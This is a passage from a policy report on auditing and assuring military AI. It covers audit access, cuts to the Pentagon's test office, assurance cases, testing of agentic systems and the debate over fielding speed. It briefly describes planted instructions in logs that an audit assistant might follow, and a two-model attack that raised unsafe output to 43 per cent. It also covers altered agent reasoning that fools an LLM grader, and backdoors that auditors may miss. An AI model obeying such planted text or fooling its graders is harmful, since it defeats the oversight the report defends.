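| Outputs alone | The error rate on inputs they supply | Why the errors occur, and whether the same model runs in the field |
| Also logs and test data | Which version ran, how field conditions compare with the test, and what operators did | Whether the training data were one-sided or poisoned |
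| Also weights and training data | Which conditions were missing from training, whether test pictures leaked into it, and whether removing suspect data cures an error | Why one picture got its score, and whether a skilled attacker's backdoor remains |

If the auditors of the quiet detector had seen only its outputs, they could have shown little more than that its alerts had halved. They resolved most of the case using logs and onboard recordings, and did not need to inspect the model's weights. Auditors who must negotiate for access should therefore usually ask for operational records first, unless they suspect poisoning.

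Secrecy makes each step harder. In Britain, classified work may require people with security clearance or "List X" contractors, which are companies approved to hold classified material on their own premises. Karner and colleagues found that some organisations keep assurance in-house partly to avoid vetting new companies, and that police forces return to the same few vetted suppliers. If clearance takes six months and the model changes every month, the version that caused concern will have been replaced six times before a new auditor can start. Even a cleared auditor may see a launcher label but not the secret report that would show whether the label was right.

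Suppliers also keep some information secret. British assurance firms often have limited access to training data and to details of how a force will use the system. Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, a law firm's summary of government plans, notes that companies without clear guidance may err towards withholding information. An auditor can still do useful work with limited access, but should state beside each finding the access it was based on.

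### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, oversees tests of major weapons and reports directly to the Defense Secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and to end its contractor support. According to his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops, and the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

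Sources differ on how many staff the office had before the cuts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites GAO's figure of 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, while Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 staff in total. The office has since regained some posts, and GAO lists 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026, 50% more than the memorandum allowed. Space and strategic warfare rose from 3 posts to 9, but land warfare, which had 19 before the cuts, rose only from 4 to 5.

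The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. But the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about 2 to almost 6 after the staff cuts, and was still nearly 4 with the 45 posts of January 2026. The number per assessor is higher, because these posts include administrative staff.

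Assessors told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Breaking Defense lists electronic warfare among the gaps in expertise, and an auditor would need that knowledge to assess a jammed detector. According to CBS News, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that managed the office's test data, lost all its tasks for the office. Assessors then had trouble getting test data for about two months. They also lost secure workspaces for classified material.

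The assessors believe these changes raise the risk that troops will receive weapons with undocumented faults. Their view is a forecast, not a count of faults, and they have an interest in the size of their office. But the loss of data and expertise is concrete, and the Pentagon has offered little evidence against their view. According to the members of Congress, it had given no analysis to justify the cuts by May 2026. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former officials said the cuts could speed up fielding but weaken independent oversight. Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, and the office is analysing its own workload.

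The office's coverage of fast-track programmes is particularly incomplete. According to the members' letter, which cites GAO, only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on one such route were on the office's list in February 2026. Assessors fear that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests. The office will probably miss an AI-enabled weapon that takes this route.

The public can also see less, because the office pulled all its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). According to Lebanon24, citing the magazine Responsible Statecraft, the Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details and identify American weaknesses. That danger is real for new findings, but it is a poor reason to withdraw 25 years of reports that any adversary could already have copied. Some direct links reportedly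 still worked after the removal.

The Pentagon's AI office has become harder to examine too. Formerly CDAO, it is now called the Super Intelligence Office, and its website names only its two top officials. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System. An outside auditor would so struggle to learn who is responsible for the programme. Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon has gone from one frontier AI vendor to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars, but assigned no office or money to it.

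Nobody outside the Pentagon seems to know how many of its staff could audit AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) found that the department had not defined or identified its AI workforce, though it may have made progress since. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) reports that the Pentagon cut over 78,000 civilian employees, about 10 per cent of the total, in 2025 without consistently analysing the effects. That audit covered all civilian jobs, so it doesn't show how many AI specialists left.

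### Britain's assurance market and planned profession

The study by Karner and colleagues comes from the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, with support from Imperial College London. It draws on a literature review and 15 interviews held from August to October 2025. This is enough evidence to identify problems but not to measure how common they are.

British intelligence agencies adopted AI before much of an outside assurance market existed, so they built their own checks. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has released one of its tools, Bailo. It stores models with their model cards and puts each card through a technical and a policy review. Interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" in defence but described its assurance of AI as immature. One said colleagues see assurance as standing still while others run towards delivery. The police hired the National Physical Laboratory to test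 live facial recognition, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company.

Building a team in-house is slow, but the organisation keeps what the team learns. Outside firms are available sooner and offer a more independent view. Without certification, however, buyers can't easily tell which firms are competent. Many firms also concentrate on frontier models, while armed forces need checks on a wider range of systems. One interviewee proposed that government set the criteria, contractors assess systems against them, and government validate the result. This seems the most practical arrangement for defence, provided the government keeps enough experts to recognise a weak assessment.

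DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's science and technology department, counts 524 companies in the AI assurance market across all sectors, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. Independent third-party firms are a small part of it. The department thinks the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, but BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* quotes an industry official who expects it to grow six-fold, about a third as much. Neither forecast is much help in estimating how many security-cleared auditors defence will have.

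According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), the government judged the market too young for firms to be certified and chose to build a profession first. In June 2026 it launched a consortium for an initial year under BCS, the chartered institute for computing. The members are working on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assurers need. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* explains that they also have to consider whether practitioners should be certified or only registered.

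By September there was still no agreed skills framework or professional body, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). None of the founding members is a defence organisation. A future certificate may therefore show that an auditor understands models and sampling, but a military customer will still have to check that the auditor has security clearance and understands jamming.

### How much audit work AI can take over

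Because armed forces have so few auditors, they will want AI to do some of the work. The members of Congress have asked Hegseth how the test office will measure its performance where AI supplements its staff. Public trials of AI on military audits appear to be scarce, so the best guide to how well AI would do is the kind of task it is given.

Comparing hashes needs only ordinary software. Language models are well suited to searching logs, matching changes with approvals and drafting test scripts, because a person can check the results quickly. They are less suited to deciding whether a blurred picture shows a launcher, a task the audited detector already has trouble with. An analyst is more likely to tell a visiting colleague than a chatbot that the night shift skips a check. A named person also has to sign the findings and defend them to a general who disputes them.

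An AI audit assistant that reads every unit's logs could reveal protected information. The Cipher Brief points out that an AI tool connected to restricted sources can include such information in a summary for someone who is not allowed to see the sources. Logs can also contain an enemy's words, such as an intercepted message with a planted instruction to treat the case as closed, which the assistant might follow. If the assistant uses the same language model as the system under audit, it may accept that system's mistakes.

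Flagging tools can save a lot of labour, but how much depends on what the auditors need to prove. Suppose a month's log has 100,000 entries, of which 200 contain a serious problem, and a tool flags 90 per cent of these and 2 per cent of the rest. People then read about 2,200 entries instead of 100,000 and find 180 problems, but they don't know that only 20 remain. If they read 300 of the unflagged entries at random and find no problems, almost 1,000 could still remain at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that fewer than 20 remain, they would have to read about 13,600 unflagged entries and find no problems.

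## The assurance case and the decision to field

Auditors mostly examine systems already in use. Before a system enters operations, a named official must decide whether to allow it, using test reports, security approvals and training records that separate offices wrote for their own purposes. An assurance case organises this material into claims, evidence and argument so that the official can see what the decision depends on.

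### A case for one detector

The top claim for an imaginary launcher detector on a surveillance drone might be that until 30 June, in daylight, over desert and below 3,000 metres, no more than 1 in 40 of the launcher labels that reach a commander will be wrong. Four sub-claims, all with invented figures, support it.

| Part | Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Site records rest on imagery less than 90 days old | An audit of 300 random records found none out of date | A building can change use the day after the audit |
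| Model | At most 10 in 100 launcher labels are wrong | In an outside laboratory's trial over 60 flights, 7 in 100 were wrong | The trial used replicas, none of them under wet netting |
| Computing | Every tablet runs the tested release | Attestation reports from 48 of 50 tablets | Two tablets have been out of contact for a week |
| Operators | Analysts reject at least 8 in 10 wrong labels | They rejected 46 of 50 planted errors | Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones |

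If 10 of 100 labels are wrong and analysts reject 8 of the wrong ones, 2 wrong labels remain among 92, or 1 in 46, which narrowly satisfies the top claim. The argument needs the computing sub-claim because the trial results can't be assumed to hold for a different release. It needs the data sub-claim because analysts check each label against the site records.

Writing the argument down shows how the top claim could be false even if all the evidence is accurate. If real errors are harder to spot than planted ones and analysts catch only 6 in 10, 4 wrong labels remain among 94, or about 1 in 24. The result for planted errors would still be correct, but it would no longer support the claim. A full case would also need a branch for missed launchers, because analysts can't correct a label that never appeared.

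### Prepare, establish, maintain

The process that Kapusta and colleagues designed at the Pentagon's AI office has three phases. In the first, "prepare", the team opens an assurance plan and describes the mission, the system and its foreseeable misuse. It then records the AI components and how people will work with them, defines the claims, and decides what evidence each claim needs and who will review it. Finally, it assigns the work and writes rules for the period after fielding. For the detector, the most important step is to fix the limit of 1 in 40 before the trial, because a team that chose the limit afterwards could pick one that its results already met.

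In the "establish" phase, the team repeatedly plans an assessment, carries it out, analyses the results, makes improvements and checks that they worked. Suppose the model gets 14 of 100 labels wrong in an early trial, most of them at dusk. The team can retrain the model or restrict the claim to daylight, and it must then test again. Reviewers examine the case as it grows. Under the written steps, teams keep iterating until the reviewers accept the case, and there is no step for abandoning a system. A force that adopts the process should add one, because a persistent team can otherwise wear its reviewers down.

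The official also need not approve everything the team asked for. The approval could cover one division, exclude the two silent tablets until they report, forbid use where the enemy has netting, and name an officer who can withdraw the detector. In Britain, the official's level would depend on the risk rating under JSP 936.

In the "maintain" phase, the team monitors performance, collects operators' complaints, controls versions and handles incidents. It reassesses the system at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears. Any of these activities can send the system back to an earlier phase. For instance, if analysts' rejections doubled in April, the team would have to find out why before relying on the assurance case until June.

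Kapusta and colleagues argue that this process would speed up fielding. Separate safety, security and legal reviews can now force developers to repeat tests or write slightly different reports for parallel offices, and one shared case would avoid some of that. This is plausible, though their paper does not measure the time saved. It also assigns no roles and sets no limits on performance or risk, so two programmes could follow every step and still accept very different levels of danger. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that practical use requires more detail.

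### How the links combine

Suppose assessors are 95 per cent confident in each of the four sub-claims, and the top claim holds only if all four do. If the sub-claims are independent, the probability that all of them hold is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

If independence cannot be assumed, the probability that all four sub-claims are true lies between 0.80 and 0.95. Each sub-claim has a 5 per cent chance of being false. If no two are ever false together, these chances add up to a 20 per cent chance that the top claim is false. If all four are false in exactly the same circumstances, that chance is 5 per cent.

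Shared causes of failure lower this risk, which may seem odd after so many warnings about them. They are harmful when one part is supposed to back up another. Suppose engineers redesign the system so that the top claim survives if either the model or the operators' sub-claim holds. With independence, the probability that the top claim holds becomes:

0.95 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 0.90

If the model and the operators fail in the same circumstances, the backup adds nothing and the figure falls to about 0.86.

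Unequal figures show where more work would help. With confidence of 0.90 in the data, 0.95 in the model, 0.99 in the computing and 0.80 in the operators, the product is about 0.68. Raising the computing figure to 0.999 leaves it at 0.68 after rounding, while raising the operators' figure to 0.90 gives 0.76. A programme with a large security budget and a short training course may therefore gain more by spending some of that money on training.

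The argument can also be wrong. If assessors are 90 per cent sure that the four sub-claims together establish the top claim, the 0.81 falls to 0.73.

Such figures are useful for comparing options but should rarely be used as a pass mark. The 0.95 is a degree of belief that a statement about one system is true, not a share of correct detections, and two honest assessors could look at the same table and choose 0.95 and 0.70. A weather forecaster who gives a 95 per cent chance of rain can compare hundreds of forecasts with what happened. An armed force doesn't have hundreds of similar detectors whose claims later proved true or false, and an enemy may change the conditions once the detector is in use.

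### The criticism that cases invite confirmation

A team that starts from the claim that its system is acceptable tends to look for supporting evidence and stop when it has enough. The people who write the assurance case usually want the system in service, and a long, well-organised document can impress a reviewer who has no time to check it.

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. It had a completed safety case, an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, after some 30 years of flying, and that the safety case work had missed serious hazards.

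One way to reduce the danger is to give a reviewer from outside the team the job of arguing that the claim is false, with a budget for their own tests. For the launcher detector, that reviewer might test a replica under wet netting, which the original trial left out. The case can also list results that counted against the claim, as Dstl advises, along with the reasons for discounting them. These measures do not remove the authors' incentives, but separate approvals are open to the same bias, and a written argument at least gives a sceptic something specific to challenge.

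### The British aviation notice

The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, grew out of the Nimrod review. Its 2025 notice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, gives guidance on AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. The notice warns that AI may bring risks that are hard to quantify in a safety case. Teams should still include these risks, along with the uncertainty in any estimate of them.

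The regulator recommends that early projects train a model on large, high-quality datasets and then keep it fixed during integration and use. Designers should also make the AI less critical to safety, for example by adding a conventional software monitor that limits what the whole system can do. A model that keeps learning in flight would be very hard to certify at present. In an uncrewed aircraft, it would probably leave a gap in the evidence, and the operator would have to compensate for that gap with manual overrides or a "kill" switch.

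The notice suggests that an AI system replacing an existing method may only need to be at least as safe overall. Suppose human controllers miss 3 of every 10,000 potential collisions and a system with AI also misses 3. The AI system meets that standard even if all its misses occur in fog, where pilots have the least chance of correcting them. Reviewers should look at the conditions in which failures occur as well as the total number.

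When no suitable standard exists, the authority still expects evidence from trials and analysis. It also expects continued monitoring for counter-evidence after approval, which directly addresses the problem of confirmation. The notice is guidance, not a binding rule, and wasn't written specifically for logistics software. But its advice to keep models fixed conflicts with a policy of replacing them every month.

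### Agentic systems and evidence that expires

Holding the model fixed isn't enough to assure an agentic system, because the system chooses tools and information as it runs. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined how much such testing could establish.

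Researchers extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, focusing on American, British and NATO practice, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. For each practice, they asked what testers must assume about the system. They identified eight assumptions and concluded that agentic systems weaken all of them.

| Testers assume that | With an agentic system |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | Two similar-looking orders may move a repair unit or leave an attack unprotected |
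| They know what inputs the system will receive | The system selects its own sources while it runs |
| Its connections are fixed | Someone can add a tool or another agent after approval |
| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences can grow |
| Evidence stays valid until a declared change | Stored memories alter behaviour while the software version stays the same |
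| The goal stays fixed | A misread order can look the same as a sensible change of priorities |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents respond to each other's free text, which no tester supplied |
| A person can supervise it | Recommendations can arrive faster than staff can judge them |

Small error rates can add up over many steps. If each of 50 steps is right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the whole sequence is right about 60 per cent of the time. If the errors are not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 50 to 99 per cent, so testing steps individually establishes little about how reliably the system will complete a whole mission.

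Agents that are acceptable individually can also be unacceptable in combination. Richard and colleagues cite a clear example, an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by using two models together, although each model complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment didn't involve a command system.

Broad claims such as "the planning agent produces sound plans" therefore lack support in the public record. Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims and judge that several could hold once the methods mature. A team might show that an agent is fit for one defined role, or that its results vary between runs only within a measured range. It might also show that evaluators can recognise a dangerous sequence of actions even when the final answer looks right, or that separate software blocks certain actions, such as reassigning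 a unit without an officer's approval. This last claim seems the most useful to a commander, because the block works regardless of the agent's goal.

Using a language model to grade an agent's steps would save labour, but the evidence for it is weak. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised the grader's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. An enemy who could influence that reasoning might make a bad run pass.

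Some evidence becomes available only once a system is in service, so Richard and colleagues treat the decision to field it as ongoing. Evidence needs an expiry condition and a named owner. An approval might end after 90 days, when someone connects a new tool, or when the agent's behaviour drifts too far from how it behaved in testing. To measure drift, engineers could keep a frozen copy of the system as approved and periodically give it a sample of live inputs. If the copy recommends holding a unit in reserve and the fielded agent keeps sending that unit forward, the agent's accumulated memory may be the cause.

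Nobody has settled how much drift should end an approval. With a tight limit, the agent could be withdrawn over harmless variation, while a loose one would let it change slowly without exceeding the limit. The paper's main findings are inferences from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods, not results from military trials, and classified programmes may have solved some of the problems. The paper largely does not assess human supervision, because measuring it requires experiments on operators and a stable system for them to supervise. Promises of human oversight for these systems therefore rest on weaker evidence than promises of testing.

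### The argument over speed

Expiry dates and repeated tests take time, and the Pentagon's leaders want new models in use sooner. Under the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, the AI office must arrange deliveries so that the latest models can be in use within 30 days of public release. Suppliers must be able to meet this schedule, though the strategy doesn't require every new model to go to every use. The strategy makes the schedule a primary criterion for buying models and lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary Hegseth describes barriers in testing and security approval as operational risks in themselves.

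Hegseth has serious reasons for fielding AI quickly. He regards military AI as a race in which models go out of date within months, and he expects feedback from operators within days to improve systems faster than long planning would. His strategy concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Stanley (2026), the head of the Pentagon's AI office, told Congress in May that the campaign against Iran was proving the value of AI in war, and that the question was no longer whether it works but how to extend it to over three million users. The strike on the school at Minab, on the first day of that campaign, makes Stanley's claim hard to accept without published error rates.

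Kane and Chaudhry, who are among the critics, write that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal. They object that the department has expanded its use of AI without a matching capacity to evaluate it, and that the cuts to its test office make the shortfall worse. They also argue that haste is self-defeating, because operators stop trusting a model and work around it when nobody has identified how it fails.

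The disagreement depends partly on how much harm delay does and how likely a new model is to have a serious hidden fault. Suppose the current model gives 8 wrong labels in 100 and its successor gives 6. At 1,000 labels a month, waiting 30 days for tests leads to 20 extra errors. Suppose also that the successor might have a fault that would cause 200 extra errors before anyone noticed. If the tests would certainly find the fault, waiting is better when the chance of such a fault exceeds 10 per cent. If they would find it only half the time, the chance has to exceed 20 per cent.

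The January strategy doesn't estimate either quantity. The right time to field a model also depends on its use. A model that drafts supply requests can go into service early because people can easily correct its mistakes, while a model that ranks targets should wait. A single 30-day goal for all uses is therefore hard to justify, though a force could meet it for office work and still hold back the targeting system.

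National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which President Trump signed on 5 June, reinforces the push. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It assigned no office or funding to assurance.

### Section 1533 and the next defence act

Congress sought both speed and checks in the defence act for fiscal 2026. Section 218 creates an alternative testing route for new software programmes to make them more agile, while section 1533 requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems. Because section 1533 is statute, the waiver board can't set it aside. But Kraus (2026) warns in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that a more risk-tolerant department may carry it out with less emphasis on safety than the text suggests.

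*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, requires a team under the head of the AI office to write a common framework with performance standards, test procedures, documentation rules and periods for validating models. The team must also match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the use, which is more sensible than one deadline for everything.

The definition of a "major" system is a weak point because a system counts only if it has at least 500 users a year, among other conditions. Maven passes that threshold with more than 100,000 users. A targeting tool with 400 users would not require the assessment, even if its mistakes could kill more people than those of a payroll assistant used by thousands.

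| Measure | Main requirement | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January strategy, new models | Deliveries that allow use within 30 days of release | In force, with no duty to publish how long each model takes |
| January strategy, waiver board | Monthly review of barriers | Hegseth says he has set it up; the strategy doesn't require it to publish waivers |
| January strategy, seven leading projects | First demonstrations by 9 July 2026 | Missed, according to Kane and Chaudhry |
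| NSPM-11 | Faster deployment, with assurance as one of four pillars | Signed in June |
| Section 1533, team | Set up by 1 June 2026 | Deadline passed |
| Section 1533, framework | Complete by 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
| Section 1533, assessments | Complete by 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |
| Fiscal 2027 defence act | Final text | Still under negotiation in November |

The Pentagon announced the launch of Agent Network, one of the seven projects, in June, so Kane and Chaudhry are not quite right that the department said nothing about the projects' status. The announcement does not establish that users have tried the system successfully, however. The law requires only briefings to the defence committees on section 1533, so the public may not learn whether the team exists. Even if the framework is on schedule, it will arrive almost 17 months after the strategy that told the department to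 speed up.

The House Armed Services Committee's May subcommittee draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act would go further by requiring the Pentagon to update its policies on AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about using force, as well as on autonomous weapons. The new policies would have to cover testing, human involvement, auditability and rapid revalidation. That would bring systems such as Maven under explicit fielding rules, even though people make the final decisions.

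The AI provisions in the fiscal 2027 NDAA may still change or disappear. The full House Armed Services Committee approved its bill on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), and the two chambers were still reconciling their versions in November (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*). The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the outlook uncertain because Democrats are about to take control of both chambers. Senator Tim Kaine expects the act and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily, *Kaine*), and in early December lawmakers had yet to agree on the spending totals (Defense Daily, *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*).

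### Relying on an ally's evidence

If the United States had already assured the launcher detector, Britain could reuse parts of the case. The release would have the same hash in both countries, so British tablets could check it against the American manifest. The model's test results would also apply if British drones used the same camera at the same heights over similar ground. But the British site records would be different, and American analysts' success at catching planted errors would be a poor guide to how well British analysts would do with different training and less time. Britain would have to produce new evidence at least for the sub-claims about data and operators.

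Secrecy limits the sharing of even the reusable parts of an assurance case. An ally may share a model's test score of 93 per cent but not the test pictures, because they would reveal what its satellites can see. The receiving country could still run the model on its own secret pictures and compare the scores. A large difference would show that the two test sets are not equivalent, or that one of the scores is wrong.

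Combining national systems creates problems that no single country's assurance case covers. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a coalition system merges the output of several national AI systems, each with its own rules of engagement and secrecy rules. When another country's system joins, the approved list of components immediately goes out of date, and it becomes less clear which national authority answers for the result.

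Common standards would help, but those available are mostly guidance. The European Defence Agency's work on trustworthy AI gives its members shared advice on problems such as unreliable confidence scores and unfamiliar inputs. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began developing a certification standard for responsible AI in 2023, and the alliance's revised AI strategy of 2024 called for a shared testing network. India launched its Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework in October 2024, with five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. An Indian evaluator and a British one would look for many of the same things, but they could agree that a system must be reliable and still disagree about whether 1 wrong label in 40 is acceptable.

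Civil aviation may offer a faster route, because aircraft makers already sell across borders. The Military Aviation Authority refers applicants to guidance from the European Union's aviation regulator and to a process standard that European and American industry bodies are writing together. If Britain and the United States required the same records in the same format, a British reviewer could at least find the gaps in an American case quickly. Section 1533 requires procedures for using assessments by other US agencies but does not mention allies, though the team may add to the framework.

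Very little is public about how China and Russia test and approve military AI. In a 2021 position paper, China called for weapons to remain under human control, but the paper gives no error rates, test conditions or names of approving officials. Public sources therefore can't establish whether the two countries' checks are looser than American ones, or whether skipping checks has made either country faster. Much of the case for speed depends on the idea of a race, but there is little public evidence about what the rivals are doing.
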